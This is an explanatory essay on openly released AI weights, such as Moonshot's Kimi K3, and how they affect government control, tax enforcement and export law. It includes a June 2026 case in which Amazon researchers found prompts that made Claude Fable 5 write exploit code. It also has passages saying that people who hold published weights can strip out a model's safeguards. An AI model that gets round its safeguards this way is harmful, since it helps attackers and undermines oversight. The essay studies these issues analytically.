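# Open release of AI code and models, and its effects on government and formal institutions

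## What does it mean to release an AI system openly?

Open release means publishing the working parts of an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that people outside the organisation that built it can run it on their own computers and change it. The developer of a closed model instead keeps it on its own servers, or a partner's, and users send it requests over the internet. OpenAI's GPT models behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude mostly work this way. Wide access does not require open release, since a closed model can be cheap and have hundreds of millions of users. But the developer of a closed model can monitor traffic, refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off, and a government can order it to do so. Neither the developer nor anyone else has this control over a model that other people run on their own computers.

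Open release matters to governments because they act largely through formal institutions, which are bodies or procedures that work by written rules. In a court, for example, written rules determine who may bring a claim, in what form, by what date, and who has to answer it. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. If two countries have the same income tax law, the one whose tax office can find undeclared earnings and collect tax on them has more state capacity. Software that anyone can run and nobody can switch off might help both the tax office and the people it audits.

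### The parts of a release

A current AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random, and training sets their values. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then do post-training, which uses examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever led to a successful attempt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that a growing share of improvement comes from post-training, though more computing power in the first stage still helps. Running the finished model doesn't change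 the weights. The computer takes the user's text, calculates a next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A developer can publish any of the pieces separately. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a useful example because it was the largest open release up to that time and was followed by talk of a ban in Washington. Moonshot made K3 available through its own services on 16 July 2026. It promised in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* to release the weights by 27 July, and it did.

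The first piece is the algorithm, usually described in a paper. A competent laboratory can learn the idea from the paper but must build the system itself. Moonshot published a technical report on K3's design and training methods. Training code saves outsiders some of the engineering, and Moonshot released parts of its toolkit. *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技 [Phoenix Technology], 2026) lists a library that moves data between chips, fast code for one of the model's main calculations, and a system of isolated test environments for training agents. The list includes no training data, which would let outsiders see what the model learned from or train a similar one themselves.

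The weights are the part of a release that can be used immediately. Agent software, often called a harness, lets a model act as well as answer. It carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeds the results back for the next step. Harnesses are fairly interchangeable. According to Moonshot AI's model description page, *Kimi K3*, the model scored 72.9 on the company's in-house coding test with Moonshot's own harness and 73.7 with Anthropic's Claude Code. An outsider with the weights therefore does not depend on Moonshot for the rest of the agent.

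Source code without weights gives an outsider much less. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), one copy of K3's weights takes about 5.56 terabytes in the 16-bit number format common in training. Some seventy graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just about hold that. But training also has to store a planned adjustment for each weight and many intermediate results, tens of terabytes in all, and Wallstreetcn puts the practical requirement at a thousand GPUs or more. It estimates that Moonshot had several thousand. The company has not disclosed the number, how much text it used or how long the chips ran. Someone with only the code still has to find the data and pay for all that computing, while someone who downloads the weights already has the result and can run K3 on eight large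 modern GPUs.

The last piece is the licence, which sets the legal terms of use. K3's licence is generous with one exception. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) notes that a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group revenue passes $20 million over any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected called that threshold comically low, because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. The clause therefore protects Moonshot's income from large competitors. A cloud company with a legal department will probably sign an agreement, but nothing technical enforces the clause, so it can't stop a criminal group from using the model.

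These distinctions also help separate two terms that people confuse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. For open-source AI, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition in 2024 that requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Hardly any releases meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the required account of the data. Exceptions outside that group include a model that a Swiss public consortium released with its weights, data and training code. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight", as Willison noted with approval, but the Phoenix headline said the model had gone open source.

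Releasing a model's weights without its training data is awkward for governments. The weights are all a person needs to misuse the model, but a public office needs the data to find out whether the model learned from skewed or tampered records.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its behaviour at a small part of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of what further training can achieve. It has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as its predecessor, K3, but had more reinforcement learning for coding, financial research and long agent tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *JFinBench* (2026) records a gain of 3.5 points over K3 on a set of Japanese financial certification exams.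 Moonshot did that work with its own staff and chips, and few outsiders could match it, but K3 is now public for others to build on.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so that the new model acquires some of the other's abilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published its large model R1 together with six much smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. Distillation does not require published weights, because a developer can also use answers bought from a closed model. A ban on open release would therefore not completely stop capabilities from spreading.

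Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. Moonshot encountered some of them when comparing K3 with closed rivals on its in-house coding test, which has 80 tasks, including some related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and on thirteen others the service fell back to a different model. Ten tasks triggered a cybersecurity guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some safeguards run on the companies' servers and cover only what passes through them. Others are in the weights themselves, and people who hold published weights can remove them.

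### Why nobody can recall a release

Weights are a file, and a copy works as well as the original. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Moonshot put them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and by the time Willison wrote about K3 the same day, seven companies were offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. If Moonshot deleted its page, new downloads from that page would stop, but existing copies would remain, and Moonshot could not identify most of their holders.

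A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its closed model can quickly correct it for every user. If the company has published the model's weights, it can offer a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Old models do fall out of use, but only as their users choose to switch to better ones.

When OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, citing the risk of malicious use. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, that November. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama only to researchers who applied, but within about a week a copy was circulating publicly. Meta released the next versions openly, including Llama 3.1 in 2024, which had 405 billion parameters. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with 671 billion parameters, under a licence with almost no conditions.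 *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes its benchmark performance as close to that of the leading models at the time. OpenAI released open weights again in August 2025 with two gpt-oss models, the smaller of which can run on a good laptop.

### The open models of late 2026

Moonshot, a Chinese company, makes the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company released it on its own service in October 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google on that list both scored 53. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called it the first time that a model due for open release had scored so highly against the frontier (the most capable models of the moment). Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December Anthropic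 had advanced again. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index from the same firm, which put Claude Fable 5.2 at 368, K3.1 Pro at 337 and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, at 323. He also found that several flagship open releases had trailed the closed leaders by roughly two to six months at launch. Other Chinese developers of large open-weight models include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Mistral makes them in France, and Nvidia in the United States.

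The gap between open and closed models depends a good deal on the test. In the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with its open model, Ergo, K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5.2 on a public set of software tasks, 77.9 to 75.2. On Amazon's private test of very long tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 13.1 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. The private test deserves some suspicion because Amazon designed it and Ergo came first on it among the open models. But Ergo scored only 20.5, and a company has little reason to invent a result that puts its product so far behind the closed models. Public benchmarks probably overstate how well open models do on long, unfamiliar work.

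These models are too large for a home computer. K3 is a "mixture of experts". In most layers, its weights are divided into 896 groups, and for any one token the model uses only 16 of them, along with some shared parts, so it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This saves calculation but not much memory, because the next token may need a different 16, so the whole file has to be within reach of the chips. Moonshot already stores most of the weights in a compact format of about four bits each, and the file is still 1.56 terabytes. AMD (2026) got K3 running on eight of its MI355X chips, which amounts to one very expensive server. Eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips hold only about 1.1 terabytes, so vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, spreads the model over two servers. These setups are enough to run K3, but Moonshot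 recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users efficiently, according to the model-access vendor CometAPI. K3.1 Pro is the same size, and Huawei has announced support for the model on its own Chinese-made chips.

A university, a ministry or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent such equipment. An individual can pay one of the hosting companies instead, but then the host can monitor the use and cut it off, much as the developer of a closed model can.

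A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about four gigabytes, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can run it offline. K3's file, by contrast, is nearly a hundred times the size of that laptop's memory. What smaller models lack is mostly knowledge. Across nine open-weight models, *JFinBench* found a strong correlation (0.82, where 1 would be perfect) between the number of parameters and the exam score, and for most models the most common kind of mistake was not knowing something. However, one DeepSeek model beat several rivals that had about twice as many parameters. Mozilla's comparison by hardware also found that the best model that runs on a single GPU scored 23 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, on which only a few points separate the leading companies. That gap may not matter for a narrow job. Mozilla gives the example of East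 African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants by holding a phone up to a leaf, using a model that runs on the phone without a network connection.

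## Why might wide access to AI weaken the state?

Many rules hold partly because getting around them is expensive. Hiding income takes a good accountant, and dragging out a dispute with a planning office takes a lawyer. If AI can do that work for almost nothing, the rule remains in force, but one of the reasons most people followed it is gone. Most arguments that wide access to AI will weaken governments build on this idea. The main versions date from 2023 to early 2025 and are forecasts. Several of their steps would hold even if no company ever published a model's weights.

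### Institutions and transaction costs

Samuel Hammond set out the argument in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), three essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He begins with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies employ people when they could buy each piece of work on the market. Coase's answer was transaction costs, meaning the trouble of finding someone, agreeing terms and checking that they did the job. Where these costs are high, it is cheaper to hire staff and give them orders.

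Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A factory's neighbours could in principle bargain with its owner over the smoke, but thousands of people can't easily negotiate one deal, so a government taxes the smoke instead. A taxi commission likewise saves passengers from having to investigate each driver.

AI makes searching, bargaining and monitoring cheaper for everyone. Some public bodies lose their purpose because people can manage without them. Others are still necessary but can't cope, because their procedures were designed when the price of human labour limited the amount of paperwork. Hammond also expects companies to adopt AI much faster than agencies do. He lists court review, procurement rules, trouble hiring skilled people and protests from public-sector unions among the things that slow American agencies down.

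Constitutional rights widen the gap, because they mostly bind the state. Suppose AI could tell from a video of someone's face whether they were lying. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so the police couldn't make a suspect take the test. But an employer could film staff secretly, and the federal law against compulsory lie-detector tests would be very hard to enforce. Hammond concludes that liberal governments will probably weaken relative to the rest of society. This could happen even if government agencies got better at everything they do.

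Hammond's recent example is ride-hailing. Phone apps let passengers find drivers directly, and customer ratings served some of the purposes of a licence. According to Hammond, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and private platforms took over much of the regulating that a public commission had done. But New York recovered some control in 2018, when it capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers. It could do this because Uber and Lyft are companies with offices, records and lawyers. The case therefore supports the claim that easier coordination can make existing rules less effective, but it is weak evidence about software that no company controls.

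### A tax rule that depends on expensive accountants

In Hammond's scenario for the early 2030s, the share of tax returns that the US Internal Revenue Service audits collapses as AI accountants make everyone's affairs more complicated, partly by using convoluted partnerships. An American partnership usually pays no income tax itself and passes its profits to the partners, who report them. If the partners are also partnerships, an auditor has to follow the money through every layer.

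Some invented figures show how such a rule could fail. Suppose a chain of partnerships would hide enough income to save a shop owner $20,000 in tax, but lawyers and accountants charge $50,000 to set one up. Richer people already own 1,000 of these chains, and the tax office has the staff to audit 200 a year, so the chance of an audit is 20%. An owner whom the office catches repays the $20,000 and pays a fine of another $20,000. The shop owner's expected gain is the tax saved, minus the fee, minus the chance of an audit times its cost:

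20,000 − 50,000 − (0.2 × 40,000) = −38,000

The shop owner pays the tax. Now suppose AI sets up the chain for $500. The expected gain becomes $11,500, which is the $20,000 in tax saved minus the $500 setup cost and $8,000 in expected penalties, and the scheme spreads. Once there are 100,000 chains, 200 audits a year cover only 0.2% of them, and the expected gain rises to $19,420 without any change in the law.

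The tax office can use AI too. If it makes each auditor a hundred times as productive, matching the fall in the fee, the office can audit 20,000 chains and return to its old rate of 20%. The scheme still pays $11,500, because the high fee had been the main deterrent. To make the scheme unprofitable again, the office would have to audit almost half of all chains, or the legislature would have to raise the fine to nearly four times the tax. Keeping up with the technology would not be enough in this case, and someone would have to rewrite the rule.

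Real tax offices may have more to gain than the example allows, because their current abilities are limited. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an IRS program that automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. These people are audited because their returns are simple enough for crude software to handle, and the burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. Better AI could read the more complicated returns of rich people.

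Agencies then have to act on the evasion they find. Bullock and colleagues also cite a field trial in which a model correctly flagged fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department was still slow and inconsistent in acting on the flags because it had no clear process for it. This is some evidence for Hammond's claim about slow agencies, though it comes from a single department.

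### The narrow corridor

A weaker state isn't always worse for its citizens, since a government that can trace all their money can also track down dissidents. Hammond therefore borrows a framework from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), a book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why some societies are free. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book. In an interview with Prospect, a British magazine, Robinson cited China as a "despotic leviathan", where the state dominates society. Yemen and Lebanon come close to an "absent leviathan", where society dominates the state. Liberal democracy needs a "shackled leviathan", where the two are in balance, and the corridor is the space where that balance holds.

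Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people without a state are not free either. Stateless societies often keep the peace through a "cage of norms", their term for what MIT News describes as restrictive social arrangements. A state can free people from these norms, but then people have to restrain the state. According to a critical review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the theory holds that the state's power has to grow to meet popular demands, while society's power has to grow to keep the state restrained. On this theory, a large increase in what citizens can do is fine as long as the state's abilities grow too.

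Bullock and colleagues apply the framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. If AGI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than in government, they expect the state to lose capacity and legitimacy, which would be a slide towards the absent Leviathan. They also warn that malicious groups could then use AGI to undermine elections or coordinate insurgencies. If the state instead gets most of the benefit, it could watch and control people far more closely, which leads to the despotic Leviathan.

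A government can regulate only what it can measure, so it keeps birth registers and demands financial reports. The political scientist James C. Scott called a society that the state can measure in this way legible. AI could make society more legible by letting officials analyse huge amounts of data in real time. It could also help people build financial structures and false identities that officials can't see through, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government office could monitor. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Digital money has already had both effects. Electronic payments made economies easier to monitor and helped to suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers a new route.

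The paper then discusses the use of AI within government, where AI agents might take over decisions that need an official's judgement, such as weighing evidence on a licence application. Nobody can punish an AI agent as they could an official, and if many agencies use the same model, it could make the same bad decision in all of them. Central software could also replace an agency's front-line staff, which would leave decisions to a few people at the centre unless someone deliberately builds in other sources of control.

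AI could also change how governments learn what citizens want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", models of individual citizens that predict their political preferences and might one day vote on their behalf. The hope is that governments would learn the views of people who never write to their representative. But if the models are inaccurate, or someone tampers with them, the government gets a false account of what the public wants.

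Nearly all of these mechanisms concern the government's own use of AI, and the worst of them lead towards despotism. Bullock and colleagues give much less space to the absent Leviathan, which depends on private groups adopting AI faster than the state. Their evidence for that is thin. By their account, US federal agencies listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in an inventory begun in 2023, though mostly for handling data and supporting decisions. In private firms, employers' restrictions and a lack of training often hold back the use of ChatGPT. The fastest adopters are probably people who don't need permission, such as freelancers and criminals. The paper also offers no way to measure the power of state or society, so it's hard to tell which way a country is moving until the change is large.

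### Suleyman's fragile states

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, raises a similar worry in *The Coming Wave*, written with Bhaskar. The book describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens let the state monopolise force and in return expect order, public services and protection from the side effects of new technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar think recent crises have already weakened many states, and that AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) would then bring a series of shocks: new kinds of violence, a flood of misinformation, lost jobs and catastrophic accidents. Hammond worries that agencies can't keep up with cheaper transactions, while Suleyman and Bhaskar worry more that a state which stops delivering its side of the bargain will lose its claim to obedience. They expect power to gather in huge companies and authoritarian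 governments, while small groups also become able to live outside the usual social structures.

Suleyman has tied this directly to open release. In an NPR interview carried by KALW (2023), he said power was becoming "compressed". An image generator, for example, packs what it learned from the open web into a two-gigabyte file that anyone can get. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that "naive open source", meaning publishing every new generation of frontier models, would spread "state-like powers" to small groups and perhaps to individuals. He compared this spread to social media, which gave ordinary people the reach of a newspaper without the licensing and accountability that publishers faced.

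He was talking about future models, a hundred to ten thousand times larger than those of 2023. He thought the release of Meta's Llama 2 that year was a good thing and had added no material risk of catastrophe. He also admitted a conflict of interest, since he ran an AI company that would benefit from limits on free competitors. It is unclear when he expected the danger to arrive. He spoke of twenty years, but in the same interview he expected models a thousand times larger within three.

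"State-like" is also an overstatement. A person running Kimi K3 on a rented server has something like a large and very fast office staff, but lacks a state's courts, police and recognised right to collect taxes. However, damaging a state takes much less than replacing one, and most of the shocks in the book involve only damage.

*The Coming Wave* proposes containment, meaning the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology, with the nation-state as the main actor. In a review of the book, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who work for the US Army, objected that no single state can expect to contain abilities that almost anyone could eventually use. They think containment has to be international, even if governments must give up some sovereignty. For example, Moonshot published the weights of K3 in China, and an American law against doing so wouldn't have stopped it.

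### From weakness to repression

Hammond and Suleyman both expect some governments to respond to losing control by imposing stricter controls. Hammond imagines cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. People might stop caring about privacy, build thicker walls, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement not to wear them wouldn't last, because each person would gain by breaking it.

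Hammond argues that the United States reacted in all of these ways after the attacks of September 2001. It strengthened airports and borders, gave the authorities new surveillance powers, and got used to both. Only 19 people had carried out the hijackings. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that fear of flying led to 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. He thinks dangerous misuse of AI will probably be rare too, but that a few serious cases could lead to rules for everyone. He therefore warns that if attackers benefit from open release before defenders have adapted, the result could be the surveillance state that the keenest supporters of open release fear.

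### What earlier technologies did to states

Hammond's "null hypothesis", or default assumption, is that spreading powerful AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. In his account, cheap printing helped English dissenters to find one another and organise against the Church, and the quarrels ended in civil war and the execution of the king. He grants that the war had many causes. Printing was already about two centuries old by then, but Hammond answers that the number of printed works only took off around that time. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but historians usually put it in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced them. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643.

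Bullock and colleagues note that printing helped governments keep records, and Hammond himself says it ultimately drove the consolidation of the modern nation-state. If AI follows the same course, states will end up stronger, but only after a long and violent interval that is still a good reason to worry. Model weights are also harder to suppress than presses were, because seizing one server leaves every other copy in place.

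Hammond also raises a precedent that fits his argument less well, the spread of railways and the telegraph. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, comparing places that railways and telegraph lines reached at different times. They found that the bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. Where monitoring was difficult, the state stayed small and relied on personal networks of trust. So easier access to information has at least once made a government much bigger. Unlike those earlier technologies, AI also helps the people the government is trying to monitor, and we can't tell from history which effect will be larger.

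Cheaper monitoring can also undermine a rule by making enforcement too thorough. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but police officers mostly use discretion in enforcing the law. The software made every rolling stop visible to regulators, who had Tesla recall it in 2022. The law had depended on officers missing or tolerating most violations.

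Authoritarian governments face fewer limits on how they use AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites research on Chinese local governments, which bought facial-recognition systems after unrest broke out and succeeded in quelling it. He also cites evidence that China exports the technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. The argument that AI weakens the state is therefore much more convincing for liberal democracies with slow agencies and strong legal rights than for a state like China.

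### Would closed models protect the state?

Keeping the best models closed looks like an obvious protection, because nobody can recall published weights. Carvalho's paper, which deliberately explores a worst case, describes the possible downsides of keeping them closed.

If advanced AI continues to need vast investment and trade secrets, he expects governments in a race with China to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, finance them, and guard their models like military secrets. The companies would gradually merge with intelligence agencies and defence contractors into what he calls "the AI complex". Other businesses would depend on its models, so it could punish a business by refusing access or by secretly supplying a worse model, which the business would struggle to prove. Automation would cut income-tax revenue just as more people needed welfare, and the government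 would have to bargain with the AI companies over new taxes. In this scenario, the security agencies gain power, but the legislature and the tax office probably lose it.

The effect also depends on which state needs protecting. The US government can give orders to Anthropic, but a government in Africa or southern Europe can't easily do so, and in Carvalho's scenario American companies could cut off its whole economy's access to AI. In a paper dated nine days after DeepSeek released R1, he took the release as a sign that things might go differently. If small organisations could build and run advanced AI cheaply, every country could have its own, and threats to withhold access would lose their force.

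Carvalho doubts that cheap models would end the concentration of power. The companies that sell applications built on the models might become the new giants, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than its equipment suppliers did. Governments might also restrict open models on security grounds, which would restore the closed companies' advantage. His hopeful scenario also needs AI to be cheap to develop as well as to run. Training a model like K3 is still expensive, so a country that relies on open weights depends on some company's willingness to publish the next model.

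Hammond also has mixed views on open release. He calls open-source models an essential check on monopoly by the state or a few technology companies, but he opposes publishing potentially dangerous models as fast as possible. In their paper, Hammond, Bullock and Krier suggest that access to some advanced abilities may need to be controlled, as it is in parts of biotechnology.

### Which steps need open release?

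Much of the argument doesn't depend on published weights. It would still hold if every capable model ran only on servers its developer controlled, at the same low price. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of openness from those of cheap AI, because open release probably lowers prices too, by letting several companies sell access to the same model and compete for customers.

| Step in the argument | With closed models only | What published weights add |
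|---|---|---|
| People file more complicated tax returns and claims | Still happens, since most of this is legal and providers will sell it | Little, apart from lower prices |
| Private platforms replace public regulators | Still happens, as it did with ride-hailing | Little |
| Companies adopt AI faster than agencies | Still happens | Either side can run a model on its own machines |
| Automation reduces income-tax revenue | Still happens | More companies and countries may share the profits |
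| People forge records or invent identities | Providers can refuse, keep logs and answer court orders | Users can remove refusals, and no provider need hold a log |
| Groups use AI for violence or to disrupt elections | Providers can close accounts | An order to shut off the model doesn't reach existing copies |
| The state uses AI to watch its citizens | Still happens, though a foreign supplier can refuse | The supplier can't refuse, but citizens get private tools too |

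Open release matters most where a provider would otherwise block the use. Hammond's example is an app that shows passers-by without their clothes. Apple would keep it out of its store, but he expects the technology to be cheap and open enough that Apple's decision won't matter. The tax example is less clear-cut. A closed provider might refuse to write a false invoice, but a chain of partnerships set up to hide income can look very much like a lawful one, so the provider would probably draft it.

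The effect of a closed provider's refusal also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In Hammond's scenario for 2028 to 2031, the gap widens, partly because fear of regulation and lawsuits drives the most ambitious open projects underground. That would keep the most powerful abilities behind company controls for longer. But as long as the lag on many tasks is only a few months, a refusal mostly just delays a determined user.

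## What can a government still control after release?

A government that objects to how people use a closed model can go to the one company that runs it. After open release, the government has to deal with everyone who holds a copy, and what it can do depends on where each copy runs. A hosting company can do some of what the developer of a closed model could, but there is no such intermediary when people run the model on their own machines.

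| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The developer can log and scan requests | The host can do the same | No outsider sees the requests |
| Identifying users | The developer has account and payment details, which may be false | Each host has details of its own customers only | There are no accounts |
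| Suspending an account | Works until the user opens another | The user can move to another host | There is nothing to suspend |
| Changing the model's rules | The developer can retrain the model or add filters for everyone at once | Each host can filter its own service | Only the user can, and may remove the safeguards |
| Withdrawing the model | Takes hours | Each host has to drop it separately | Existing copies keep working |
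| Ordering the developer to do any of these | Works if the government has power over the developer | The order reaches only the developer's own service | The developer has no means of complying |

A government has none of these controls over a copy that the user runs. It keeps weaker versions of them at hosting companies, except that an order to the developer doesn't bind the other hosts. It can also still forbid a developer in its own country to publish its next model. Identifying users is difficult even for closed models, which is why an American order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown in June 2026.

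### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that made Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's version of what followed, from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused.

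On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule applied in every country and to Anthropic's own staff. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

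Other AI companies would have had the same trouble, because users can fake their location, and location doesn't establish nationality. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a Canadian in Canada may be free to receive some technical information without a licence, while a South African living in the United States may need one for the same information.

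The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The letter granting this permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the original controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored it worldwide on its own services on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown, and customers of the big cloud platforms got it back soon afterwards.

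By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that checks requests, to catch the Amazon technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* records user complaints about this. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

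It's less clear that the shutdown made anyone safer. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, and every one it tested could write the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model than K3. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and officials may have worried more about what else people could do with the bypass. But if the tests are right, anyone who wanted that particular help could have got it elsewhere throughout the nineteen days.

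The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June, the day after the order. It published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the release "the market's reply" and say the timing was no coincidence. A model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained in a day, so the order can at most have affected the timing and the advertising. Z.ai's description on the Hugging Face page *GLM 5.2 FP8* does advertise the model as having "no regional limits".

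By 17 June nine companies were offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter. Almost all charged less than a third of the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input text and about a seventh for output text. In early July the American chipmaker Nvidia added the model to its own service, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) page lists the deployment area as "Global". To withdraw GLM-5.2 as it had withdrawn Fable, Commerce would have needed an order for every host, including those abroad, and those orders would not have covered people who had already downloaded the file.

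The government can also influence closed developers without formal orders. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau behind the June letter, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at [its] disposal" (S&P Global, 2026). Z.ai has much less reason to comply with U.S. government requests.

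### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter rested on a new reading of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these rules and can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

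The regulations also treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A typical case would be showing secret chip designs to a visiting engineer. But a person who asks Fable a question gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

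Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can collect enough of the model's answers to distil it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, which computers run. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but the law doesn't count that possibility as a release. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

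Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which the controlled technology is the model's answers. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack tool might qualify. Some evidence suggests that models produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers plain questions, and every model gave information that would probably fall under the separate controls on military technology. The testers didn't build anything to check that the answers were correct. Even under this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

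The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the agency lacked that power. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion the result it wanted but left the legal question unsettled.

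### Why export law leaves published weights alone

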